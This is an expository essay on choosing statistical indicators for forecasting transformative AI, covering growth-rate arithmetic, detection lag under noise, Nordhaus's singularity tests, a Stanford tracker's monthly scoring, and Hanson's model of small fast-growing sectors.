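# Choosing Indicators for Forecasting Transformative AI: Units, Reference Classes and Missed Changes in Growth

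## What makes a change in growth rate visible

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody can directly measure how close it is, so forecasters follow indicators such as world output, the revenue of AI companies, test scores, and the share of AI research done by AI systems. Forecasters disagree over which indicators deserve attention, and much of the disagreement is statistical. One indicator may show a sharp change in growth while another, covering the same economy over the same years, shows no such change for decades.

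The term "transformative AI" goes back to Karnofsky (2016), who defined it in two ways for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Loosely, it is AI that precipitates a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Any one of three things meets his more detailed definition: AI able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition; AI able to do the tasks behind most full-time jobs, or behind more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of human workers; or a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser wrote that readers kept underestimating the scale Karnofsky had in mind. He charted six measures of human empowerment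 and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) adds that the new transition would be much faster than the earlier ones.

Other writers define transformative AI by a growth rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, cites his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who defines it as AI that makes gross world product (the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year) grow by 20 to 30% a year, about ten times the present pace. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal require total factor productivity to grow at least 3 to 5 times as fast as its historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra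 labour and capital do not account for.

These definitions could be met on different dates. Karnofsky's wage criterion concerns what AI systems can do and at what price, so a laboratory could satisfy it in a year when the national accounts look ordinary. Cotra's definition cannot be met until output changes. The choice of definition therefore partly determines which indicators a forecaster watches.

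### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in every period. If g is the continuous growth rate, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by g, or about 0.69/g. Output that grows at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and at 0.1% it needs almost 700. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019 by the figures of Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which works out at about 3.6% a year. (Yearly percentages and continuous rates nearly agree when growth is slow. At 30% a year they no longer do: the doubling time is 2.6 years, where the shortcut gives 2.3.)

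Size plays no part in exponential growth. If two populations each grow at the same rate, their union does too, a point that Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, takes from a 1960 article by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. In hyperbolic growth, size does matter. The growth rate rises with the level y of the thing that grows:

growth rate = s × y^B, with B greater than zero.

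Here s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to scale. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. With B = 1 and a first doubling of 100 years, the next takes 50 years, the next 25, and infinitely many doublings fit within 200 years. A hyperbolic curve therefore reaches infinity at a finite date. No economy will do this, and Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world system may be less stable than standard growth theory implies. His preferred estimate of B, for world output since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last.

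Some writers reserve the word "hyperbolic" for the case B = 1. In a comment under the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman objected that evidence against B = 1 leaves the larger question open, because any B above zero still sends the curve to infinity. Growth can also speed up in steps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the past into growth modes, long periods in which output grows at a roughly constant rate.

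Doubling times are easy to picture but hard to compare reliably. They vary roughly inversely with the growth rate, so a small error in a slow rate produces a large error in the doubling time. If the rate is uncertain by half a percentage point either way, an economy growing at 1% has a doubling time of between 47 and 139 years, while one growing at 30% has a doubling time of between 2.6 and 2.7 years. If the error is as large as the rate itself, the doubling time has no upper limit. A large change between two ancient doubling times may therefore reflect a difference in growth rates too small for historians to measure.

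### Four choices behind an indicator

Someone building an indicator has to choose how often to record it, how much of the world to combine in each figure, and what unit to count in. The first two choices determine the granularity of the series. Forecasting from the series also requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to learn from.

Whether a change in growth rate is visible depends partly on the time between records. Suppose an economy grows at 0.1% a year for 900 years and then at 2% for 100 years. Output multiplies by about 2.5 in the first period and by 7.4 in the second. A historian who has only the first and last figures sees an eighteenfold rise over a thousand years, equivalent to steady growth of 0.29% a year. At that rate output would double about every 240 years, but it actually doubled about every 690 years before the change and every 35 years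 after it. With one more record, at year 500, the historian would calculate growth of 0.1% a year in the first half and 0.48% in the second. The historian would then know that growth sped up, but may date the change 400 years too early and will put the new rate at a quarter of its true value.

Real records have this shape. In Roodman's series, the first two points are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each successive doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, and it puts the first at 1,000 years. That whole millennium therefore gets a single growth rate of about 0.07% a year, whatever booms and collapses took place within it.

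Finer time steps also have a drawback, because they keep noise and seasonal swings that can obscure the trend. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) describes aggregation over time as a low-pass filter, which removes these fluctuations but loses some information. The amount lost depends on the speed of the process. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) measures a related effect, how aggregation changes the strength of patterns that have a direction in time. In a fast system, summing over five periods cut the pattern's strength per period to 0.106 of its original value. In a slow system, summing over two periods raised it to 1.19 times the original value, and summing over five left 0.817. Although a directional pattern differs from a break in growth, a change in growth that disappears in coarse data may also have been real, and with a model of the process one can calculate how much it should have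 faded.

Combining sectors or countries has a similar effect. The growth rate of a total is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares. If a sector with 1% of output jumps from 2% growth to 50% while everything else stays at 2%, total growth rises from 2% to only 2.48%.

The choice of unit can create or remove a break in growth even when the underlying events are the same. A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 2 every year grows by 2% at first and by 1% once it reaches 200, which is a slowdown only if growth is measured in percentages. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that constant increments fit total factor productivity better than constant percentages across countries and periods. "Real" growth also depends on which year's prices serve as weights. *Violation of Invariance of Measurement for GDP Growth Rate and its Consequences*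 (2015) describes three hypothetical islands that reach the same productivity after 98 years by different routes, but have official average growth rates of 3.6%, 3.1% and 2.2%.

Davidson shows how much a growth forecast depends on the reference class. Output per head in the United States has grown at a steady 2% or so a year for 150 years, and a forecaster who uses that period will expect similar growth to continue. Over the past 10,000 years, however, growth has accelerated. World output growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, and a naive extension of that sequence reaches 30% within decades. The two records differ in unit as well as length, since the first measures output per head and the second measures total output. Davidson gives weight to both, with more on the recent record for the near future and more on the long one for distant dates.

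### How long noise can hide a shift

Annual growth moves around for reasons unconnected with the long-run rate, among them harvests, recessions and errors in the accounts. Call the standard deviation of these yearly movements s, and let the true growth rate rise by d. The average of n years of growth has a standard error of s/√n. An observer who wants the shift to equal two standard errors therefore has to wait

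n = (2s/d)² years.

If s is 1.5 percentage points and d is 1 point, that is nine years. Because of the square, a shift of half a point takes 36 years to appear. But a jump from 3% to 20% would be visible in the first annual figure.

The estimate of nine years is optimistic because the formula assumes that the old growth rate is known exactly and that errors are independent from one year to the next. If the observer has to estimate the old rate from 30 equally noisy years, the wait grows to about 13 years, and if only nine earlier years exist, no wait is long enough. Good and bad years tend to cluster, and with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring years, the wait grows from nine years to about 16. Clustered errors can also mean that the assumed trend is wrong. Roodman's example, in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, is an S-shaped curve that predicts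 almost no population growth after 1950. Population kept climbing, so the errors after that date all fall on the same side.

Even with both assumptions in place, the average has only an even chance of clearing the bar after nine years, because random variation is as likely to lower it as to raise it. The observer needs 20 years for a chance of about five in six. Lowering the bar shortens the wait, but in the simulations in *Adaptive local VAR for dynamic economic policy uncertainty spillover* (2023), lower critical values raise more false alarms as well as detecting more breaks. More elaborate tests also involve a wait. *Sequential testing for structural stability in approximate factor models* (2017) finds some delay in every case it considers, and the delay grows at least as fast as the square root of the sample size. Dating a break can be even harder than detecting one. In an application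 to real GDP growth, *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (2018) reports a least-squares estimate more than 40 years away from its full-sample value, compared with 7 years for the paper's own method.

Monthly figures help only a little. The shift over a month is a twelfth of d, but independent noise shrinks only by the square root of twelve, so the formula gives 108 months, which is still nine years. Frequent data date the break more exactly and avoid the wait for the next annual release, but they do not make a small shift easier to distinguish from noise. It helps more to use a series in which the shift is larger relative to the noise. In the sector that jumped from 2% to 50%, the shift is 48 points, and one annual figure is enough to detect it even if the sector's yearly noise is 10 points. In the total, the initial shift of 0.48 points would take 39 years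 to detect if it stayed that size. But after five years the sector would make up about 6.5% of output and add about 3 points to total growth, so the change would become visible in the total a few years later than in the sector. Watching sectors gives those few years of warning but raises the risk of false alarms, since about one in forty sectors should exceed a two-standard-error threshold by luck.

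### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists who study recessions classify indicators by whether they turn before the economy as a whole (leading), with it (coincident) or after it (lagging). The encyclopedia entry *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* describes an index of each kind. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, points out that water at 150°F shows no bubbles, but anyone who has watched its temperature rise from 70°F can predict that it will bubble at 212°F. In this example, temperature is a leading indicator of boiling, bubbles are a coincident indicator, and steam on the kitchen window is a lagging indicator.

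An indicator leads or lags only in relation to a target. In The Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?* (2022), the target is a coincident index that combines employment, production, income and sales, and the leading index is meant to forecast it. For transformative AI, the target is in dispute. World output is a coincident indicator if the target is a surge in growth, but a lagging one if the target is the arrival of the machines that cause the surge. Analysts can check which series led the last several recessions, but transformative AI has not happened yet, so forecasters can only test indicators against the reference class they have chosen.

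Karnofsky would track underlying quantities that change fairly regularly, such as the size and cost of AI models. He doubts that a scale of AI capability would work, because experts would argue about how to define it. METR, a research organisation, later attempted such a scale with its time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

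There are three competing views on what forecasters should watch. Some people favour world output, because its long record already contains accelerations and it includes everything that AI might change. Others favour small, fast-growing parts of the economy, where a new growth rate can be visible before it shows in the total. A third group thinks output of any kind will move too late, and that forecasters should watch what AI systems can do and how far they automate AI research. These groups disagree about whether AI will raise output before or after it becomes powerful enough to matter in other ways, and whether anyone can recognise the important sector while it is still small. They also disagree about which past accelerations resemble the one AI might cause, and whether it would show up in the usual units at all.

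## The case for watching total economic output

National accounts value each use of AI at roughly what buyers pay for it. A system that finds a new drug and one that handles customer complaints both add to the same total, while a system that only passes examinations adds nothing. A forecaster who watches this total doesn't have to guess which industry AI will change first. The total is also hard to game. AI companies choose which test scores to publish and can train models on similar questions, but they can raise gross world product only by selling something that people want. Output records go back far enough to include earlier accelerations in growth, whereas most AI tests are a few years old. Cotra defines transformative AI as a rate of output growth, so anyone who uses that definition and watches a different indicator has to infer output from it, which adds a possible source of error.

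The history of computing shows why the weighting matters. By the estimate of Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Someone who took that series as a guide to the whole economy would have expected a boom. Instead, growth in US total factor productivity peaked in the 1950s, slowed sharply after 1970 and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, points out that production also needs labour, energy and materials. Buyers' habits matter too. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, he finds that people spend a slightly smaller share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest, which lowers growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. (Information technology is an exception, since its share of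 spending rose while its prices fell.)

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and diffusion, which is the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that a technology has its large effects only through diffusion. A model's bar exam score, for example, is a poor guide to how much legal work it can take over, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. They cite electricity as a precedent. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, and the big gains came decades later, after owners had reorganised factories around many small motors. On this view, forecasters should ask how many people use AI, for how much of their work, and with what effect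 on production.

AI's effect on production has been modest so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI use is growing rapidly but that most American firms use it lightly or not at all. They judge its effect on aggregate productivity to be small, and think a recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. Slow diffusion would produce this pattern, but so would AI systems that were still slightly short of what employers need and about to spread quickly. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single year's adoption figures.

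Diffusion data can also reveal changes that disappear in a total. In the payroll records behind Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown by 1.1% a year since November 2022, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, who made up only 7.4% of the sample, employment has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% in the least exposed. The lab acknowledges that the cause is disputed, and cites a Danish study that found a similar age pattern but no link to whether a firm encourages the use of AI.

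### How much warning output would give

Output can serve as a warning only if its growth speeds up before AI's influence becomes overwhelming. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test for this in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). A takeoff is the transition from AI having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also gives a version with longer periods, an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, so historians can look for the same pattern in earlier accelerations.

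"Slow" is relative here, since a four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, puts growth since 1900 at about 3% a year, which doubles output every 20 to 30 years. After a long spell at 3%, two years of 40% growth would pass the test, because output would have multiplied by 1.03² × 1.4², or 2.08, over the most recent four years. A smooth acceleration passes easily and gives more notice. Roodman estimates that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. At that rate, doublings of 20, 14, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1.3 years would precede the first one shorter than a year, which would start about a decade after the start of the four-year doubling.

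Christiano thought in 2018 that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one. He reasoned that worse versions of a technology usually come before better ones. Before anyone builds AI that can double world output in a year, someone will probably build AI that is very useful, and competing companies will use it as soon as it is profitable. People who expect a fast takeoff often point to human evolution, in which a fairly small change from the brains of our ape ancestors produced an enormous gain in power. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build a technological civilisation, so that ability could jump once it began to matter, whereas AI developers aim at usefulness from the start. He also doubted that self-improvement would cause a fast takeoff, because AI that is mediocre at AI research should arrive, and speed up research, before AI that is excellent at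 it.

These arguments are about what AI systems can do, and they apply to output only if firms have time to deploy the weaker systems. Suppose two years separate very useful AI from overwhelming AI, and hospitals and factories take five years to adopt anything new. World output might then fail the test even though capability improved smoothly. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become overwhelming on that schedule, but if it did, the slow diffusion they describe would remove much of the warning that Christiano expects from output.

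### Signs that should come before the surge

Nordhaus (2021) considers an economic "singularity", a boundary after which improvements in information technology and AI make growth rise rapidly. He looks for quantities that would move before that boundary and presents his tests as a source of early warning. The paper's 2017 draft dates the singularity to the moment when growth passes 20% a year. At that rate output doubles in 3.8 years, close to Christiano's four-year doubling.

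The tests come from a model with two inputs, labour and information capital. Information capital includes computers and software, and it improves at a steady rate. In the model,

output growth = α × (growth in capital + improvement in capital) + (1 − α) × growth in labour,

where α is capital's share of national income, provided that markets are competitive. What happens to α depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when capital becomes relatively cheap. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, α falls towards zero, and faster computers eventually stop mattering to growth. If it is above 1, α rises towards 1. Output then consists almost entirely of what capital produces, part of that output becomes new capital, and growth accelerates without limit.

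Nordhaus simulated the second case with a fixed labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth explodes after about 70 years. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* observes that the rate of innovation never changes in this simulation. A forecaster who tracked only the improvement of computers would therefore record the same 10% every year and miss the rise in capital's share of income over the decades before the explosion. This is a good argument for watching the economy as well as the technology.

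The table lists the six signs, the findings of the 2017 draft, and how the Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since treated each sign.

| Sign | Finding of Nordhaus | Treatment by Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous; estimates lie close to 1 | Omitted; timely estimates are hard to maintain |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative | Included |
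| Rising capital share of income | Positive, but about a century from the singularity | Included |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative | Omitted; the expected direction is unclear |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive, but more than a century away | Included |
| Rapid productivity growth that the accounts miss | Negative | Omitted for now; no regular estimates exist |

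The last sign addresses a common complaint that official statistics overlook the benefits of digital technology. Nordhaus accepts that they underestimate growth in some products, such as mobile phones. But if computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, the industries that buy them would produce more than their measured inputs could explain, and total factor productivity in those industries would rise quickly. Nordhaus looked outside information technology and found no broad rise through 2014. His check is weaker for free services that consumers use directly, because their value would not show up in any other industry's productivity.

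Nordhaus's dates are less reliable than the signs themselves. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%. The actual share was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year on the steepest of his recent trends, and he extended that trend to estimate that it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. But in his model effective capital per worker grows ever faster, which would make the share rise faster than this straight line. Nordhaus also says that economists don't understand why the share has been rising, and that housing or faulty measurement may account for part of the rise. Davidson thinks the absence of early signs is a plausible reason to doubt that explosive growth will arrive by 2050, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will arrive later.

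### Scoring the signs every month

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker reports signs of this kind each month for the United States. When the lab launched it as the "Takeoff Tracker" in June 2026, director Erik Brynjolfsson said that "we cannot afford to rely on anecdotes or lagging indicators of AI's effects". But the tracker's page, *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), says the lab chose direct measures of economic effect over "more leading, speculative indicators". The lab reasons that any transformation of growth must eventually show up in these direct measures.

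The tracker has 12 indicators. Three are the growth rates of output, total factor productivity and labour productivity. Another is the real interest rate on ten-year government bonds, which should rise if machines become more productive or if people expect to be much richer, although bond prices may not be a reliable forecast. The fifth is capital's share of income. Two more measure how much of the money spent on a product ends up with the owners of capital, counting its whole supply chain; a value of 100% would mean that machines were reproducing themselves without paid labour. The remaining five are the shares of computing equipment, software and research in the capital stock, and the growth rates of energy use and electricity generation.

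For each indicator, the lab calculates in six steps how unusual the current value would be if the series had stayed at its 2010 level.

1. The lab puts every series on a scale where higher values point towards transformation. It converts each share p into its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
2. It fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It allows the deviations from the line to be autocorrelated, so that a high value tends to follow a high value.
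3. From the fitted model it simulates an artificial history, then fits the same kind of model to that history. Repeating this many times shows how far the line might be wrong by chance.
4. With each refitted model it simulates values for the years after 2019. It centres them on the line's height in 2010 and does not extend the slope.
5. It averages the actual data over one year and compares the result with one-year averages of the simulated values.
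6. A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild. Values at or below the 20th percentile count as contradictory, and everything in between is neutral.

In the update of 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence of transformation: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in private fixed assets. Four showed mild evidence: real interest rates, computing equipment, software's share of software and research combined, and electricity generation. Six were neutral, including growth in output, total factor productivity and labour productivity. The lab saw no decisive evidence.

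The May reading had been two strong, three mild and seven neutral. The difference is the real interest rate, which an earlier version of the page listed as neutral. The note beside it says in both versions that rates are elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. A small movement across a cut-off is enough to change the score.

If every series had stayed at its 2010 level apart from ordinary fluctuations, about one in five of the 12 indicators, or 2.4 on average, would still fall in the mild or strong category by chance. Six are in those categories now. If the indicators were independent, six or more would fall there only about 2% of the time. But three of the 12 describe the make-up of the same capital stock, so they are likely to move together, and some series had a trend long before generative AI.

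### What the flat baseline does

A share that was already rising before 2010 can reach the strong category without any change in its trend. Suppose it rises by 0.47 points a year, the rate Nordhaus used for capital's share, and its yearly averages vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 1 point. Ignoring the logit scale and errors in the fitted line, the cut-off for strong evidence is about 1.6 points above the 2010 level, and the trend alone takes the share past that by 2014. Even if the share had stopped rising in 2019, it would still be 4.2 points above its 2010 level in 2026 and would count as strong evidence.

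The bias is in the opposite direction for a series that was falling. If it lost half a point a year, the old trend would put it 8 points below its 2010 baseline by 2026. A recovery that lifted it 5 points above that trend would be a large break, but the series would still be 3 points below the baseline, so the evidence would count as contradictory in the tracker.

The lab deliberately chose this baseline so that a falling series must climb back before it counts as evidence for transformation, and a rising one must drop back before it counts as evidence against. It also wants to count the persistence of a trend, or the retention of gains made between 2010 and 2019, as evidence in its own right. Nordhaus's model provides a sound reason for this, because capital's share in the model can rise for decades before growth explodes. Treating the rise as normal would ignore the process that matters.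 However, housing costs could also cause the same rise, and the score cannot distinguish between the two causes.

With a trend baseline, the lab would extend the fitted line past 2019 and check whether the data lay above it. A capital share that continued on its old path would be neutral, and one that had stopped rising in 2019 would be about 3 points below the line and count as contradictory. This is the better test for a forecaster who wants to know whether growth has changed, but a small error in the slope produces a larger error in the line's height the further the line is extended. For a line fitted to 1997 to 2019 with independent errors, the uncertainty about its height in 2026 is nearly three times that in 2010.

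Both strong readings would probably disappear under a trend baseline, because the lab's notes describe each series as continuing its historical upward trend. Other scores could rise. Computing equipment's share of all business equipment fell from 2000 until 2015 and has since returned to its level in the early 2000s. That recovery would look larger against an extended downward trend than against a flat baseline. So would a rise in real interest rates, which fell for most of the two decades before 2019.

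A trend baseline could mislead most when applied to productivity. American productivity growth slowed after the mid-2000s, so a line fitted to those years slopes downwards, and by 2026 it could be low enough to make ordinary growth look like a surge. The flat baseline avoids that false alarm, so its neutral readings for productivity growth are more credible than its strong reading for capital's share.

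## The case for watching small parts of the economy that grow fast

American output and productivity are growing at ordinary rates, but the economy can still contain a small sector that already grows as fast as the whole economy will later. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, drew this idea from his model of growth modes. He wrote that a new mode might already exist "in small quantities" well before anyone could see its effect on total growth. In his account, the new sector grows at a constant fast rate alongside the old one, and total growth speeds up only because the new sector's share of the economy rises.

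Farming fits this account. Hanson places the shift from hunting to farming around 5000 BCE, but populations living on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown exponentially for several millennia before that. Someone who counted farmers separately could have measured the next growth rate long before it showed in world population. In a 2025 column for the Taipei Times, the economist Diane Coyle calls GDP growth a lagging indicator of structural change at best, because steam power and electricity took decades to register in official statistics. If totals are that slow, the obvious remedy is to track their components, but this requires knowing which ones to track.

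### Scientific journals in 1750

Hanson looks for processes that were already doubling at about the industrial rate, which he puts at every 6 to 15 years, while the rest of the economy was still growing slowly. His candidate is science, because the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. World output didn't grow as fast as the number of journals until the twentieth century, so someone counting journals would have had well over a hundred years of warning.

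The figures come from *Little Science, Big Science*, a 1963 book by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. By Price's measures, the number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, the number of American engineers every 10, and the number of journals before 1750 every 30. With so many series to choose from and a target as wide as 6 to 15 years, one of them was likely to match. The start of the trend is also approximate. Hanson (1998), in a mailing-list message titled *Why growth may stay slow*, read it off a chart in the same book as about 1730. Hanson says the match supports his interpretation only weakly.

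Cotton mills and other early industries sold their products, so their share of output can in principle be calculated, but nobody knows what share 100 journals represent. A journal count might therefore show the next growth rate without showing when total output will grow at that rate.

### A new sector that starts at 0.1% of output

When the share is known, the date follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the old part of an economy doubles every 15 years and a new part doubles every year. Their continuous growth rates are 0.693/15, or 4.6%, and 69.3%. If w is the new part's share of output, then

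total growth = (1 − w) × 4.6% + w × 69.3% = 4.6% + w × 64.7%.

At the start w is 0.1%, and the new part adds less than 0.1 percentage points to total growth. It adds a full point when w reaches 1/64.7, or 1.55%.

The wait depends on the ratio of the new part to the old. Each year the new part doubles once and the old part completes a fifteenth of a doubling, so the ratio completes 14/15 of a doubling and takes about 1.07 years to double. It has to rise from 0.1/99.9 to 1.55/98.45, a 15.7-fold increase, which takes 3.97 doublings, or about 4.3 years. For the new part to reach 10% of output, the ratio has to rise 111-fold, which takes 6.8 doublings, or 7.3 years. Total output then grows at 0.9 × 4.6% + 0.1 × 69.3%, or about 11% a year.

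| Years from the start | New part's share of output | Total growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 4.3 | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| 6.0 | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| 7.3 | 10% | 11.1% |
| 10.7 | 50% | 37% |

With yearly noise of 1.5 points, a single annual figure for total growth passes the two-standard-error threshold in year 6, when growth is 3 points higher. The new part makes up half the economy less than five years later. A forecaster who had followed the new part from the start would have had six more years of warning. Spotting it at 0.01% of output, a tenth of its size at the start, would add another 3.6 years, though there are many more sectors of that size to search.

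Christiano reasons similarly in a comment under *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* He imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. By the time it makes up 10% of output, it adds about 5 percentage points a year to growth, and a year or two later it adds 10. This can look like a sudden jump to someone who sees only total output, even though no part of the economy jumped. Christiano still doesn't expect a fast takeoff from it. The worked example is consistent with his view, since output first doubles within four years shortly after year 10 and never quite doubles within one year.

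### Hanson's simulated transition

A faster new growth mode gives much less notice. Hanson simulated a next transition in which output eventually doubles every 2.3 weeks, a figure he extrapolated from earlier transitions. He set the first noticeable effect in 2041 for illustration. In the simulation, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BCE and 2040. Someone who relied on yearly totals would see nothing unusual one year and a departure from trend the next, which amounts to about one year of notice.

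Even this may be generous. Hanson describes the 6% as an increase over the previous growth rate, which could mean six percentage points or 6% of a rate of about 5%. Nobody could miss the first, but the second is a change of only 0.3 points, which ordinary noise would hide for at least another year. Later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of growth clearly leaving its normal range, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

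The change would be far more abrupt if the outputs of the old and new modes were simply added together. If the ratio of new to old output doubled every 2.3 weeks, the new mode would go from 0.1% to 10% of total output in about 16 weeks. The simulation takes years because Hanson assumes that the new mode depends on the old one as heavily as industry depended on farming.

### When the new part needs the old one

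To allow for this dependence, Hanson replaces the sum of the two parts with

output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a).

If a is 1, the parts add up. If a is below 1, each part is worth more when there is more of the other, and Hanson calls them complements. (Economists usually reserve that word for cases where a is below 0, so that the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − a), is less than 1.) Total growth is still a weighted average of the two growth rates, but the weight on the new part is new^a/(old^a + new^a). In a competitive market, this weight equals the new part's share of spending.

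The ratio of the two shares now doubles a × 14/15 times a year, so every wait in the worked example is divided by a. The table changes only a and keeps the same growth rates and starting share of 0.1%.

| Value of a | Where it comes from | Years until total growth is 1 point higher | Years until the new part's share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Hanson's estimate for farming replacing hunting | 1.8 | 3.0 |
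| 1 | Simple addition | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.2 | The elasticity of 1.25 in Nordhaus's simulation | 21 | 36 |
| 0.094 | Hanson's estimate for industry and farming | 45 | 77 |
| Below 0 | Labour or another old input becomes the bottleneck | Never | Never |

Growth in the quantity of the new product is therefore a poor guide to timing. When a is 0.2, the quantity still doubles every year, but the price falls almost as fast, so spending on the product rises by only about 18% a year. Someone who counted units would expect total growth to rise within about four years, which would be 17 years too early. Computers in Nordhaus's data behaved somewhat like this, since decades of falling costs did not raise total growth.

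Hanson makes the same point about computers in the IEEE Spectrum article. He argues that the value of doing one task well usually depends on how well people do other tasks, and concludes that no improvement confined to one small sector could cause the next jump in growth. Manufacturing, for example, made up less than 10% of American output when he wrote. If manufactured goods cost nothing to make, and people wanted them in fixed proportion to everything else, the freed resources would give a one-time increase in output of about 11%.

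This is compatible with his remark that a new mode starts small, because a sector that starts small can spread beyond its original role. Cheaper mining lowers the price of ore, but buyers need only so much more of it. A machine that could do most human work could move from one industry to the next, and about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. A forecaster choosing a sector to watch should therefore ask both how fast the sector grows and how much of the rest of the economy its product could replace.

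Economists disagree about how far AI could go in this respect. Jones and Tonetti measure how much automation contributed to American growth over the past 70 years, and use the results to calibrate a model of AI's future effects. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor argues that AI has already left the old trend. According to the post, AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, but it is still too small to appear in Jones's data, which end between 2017 and 2023. The worked example shows that this is possible. But a promoter of any small sector could also say that it was too small to appear in old aggregate data, so the claim needs support from the growth of AI itself and from evidence that AI can take over the remaining tasks. For that evidence, Bayesian Investor relies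 on the rising length of tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests, and assumes that the pattern extends to physical work.

### Most fast sectors slow down

Hanson raises the main objection to his own proposal. He writes that many processes grow much faster than the economy, but almost all of them slow down as they come up against its total size. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that total growth rises to match its own. He counts two such cases, farming and industry, in two million years of human growth. Between 1950 and 2003, he finds no technology that had much effect on world growth, despite enormous technical change.

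In a 1951 article, Price found a slowdown of this kind in science by counting the papers published in a single field. The count doubled every 11.8 years from 1760, but around 1880, after about ten doublings, growth became linear, with roughly the same number of papers added each year. A forecaster who extrapolated the exponential trend in 1875 would have been wrong within a decade, despite having more than a century of steady growth as evidence.

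Price expected science as a whole to level off too. Pendlebury writes in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that Price knew the literature could not keep doubling every 10 to 15 years. But Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025) write in *The Scientization of Science* that the plateau he predicted has not arrived, and that researchers still publish more papers each year in a growing number of journals. One field levelled off while others kept the total rising. Sceptics who expect a fast-growing series to flatten can therefore also be wrong for a long time, and a broad count is safer to watch than a single field, product or company.

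A high growth rate alone is weak evidence that a sector is a lasting new mode, because a sector that will stall looks the same while it is small. Whether growth falls as the sector's share rises is more informative. Suppose that a sector can never exceed 1% of output, and that its growth advantage over the rest of the economy shrinks in proportion to the room left below that limit. At 0.1% of output it keeps nine-tenths of its original advantage, and an observer would probably mistake the shortfall for noise. After another 3.4 years it has 0.5% of output and half its original advantage, while an unlimited sector would have 0.9% and no slowdown. The difference is clear by then, almost a year before the unlimited sector would add one percentage point to total growth. The limited sector never adds more than about 0.2 points.

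If the ceiling is 10% of output, however, the sector takes about seven years to lose half its advantage, and by then total growth will have risen by more than a percentage point. Early data can only rule out low ceilings.

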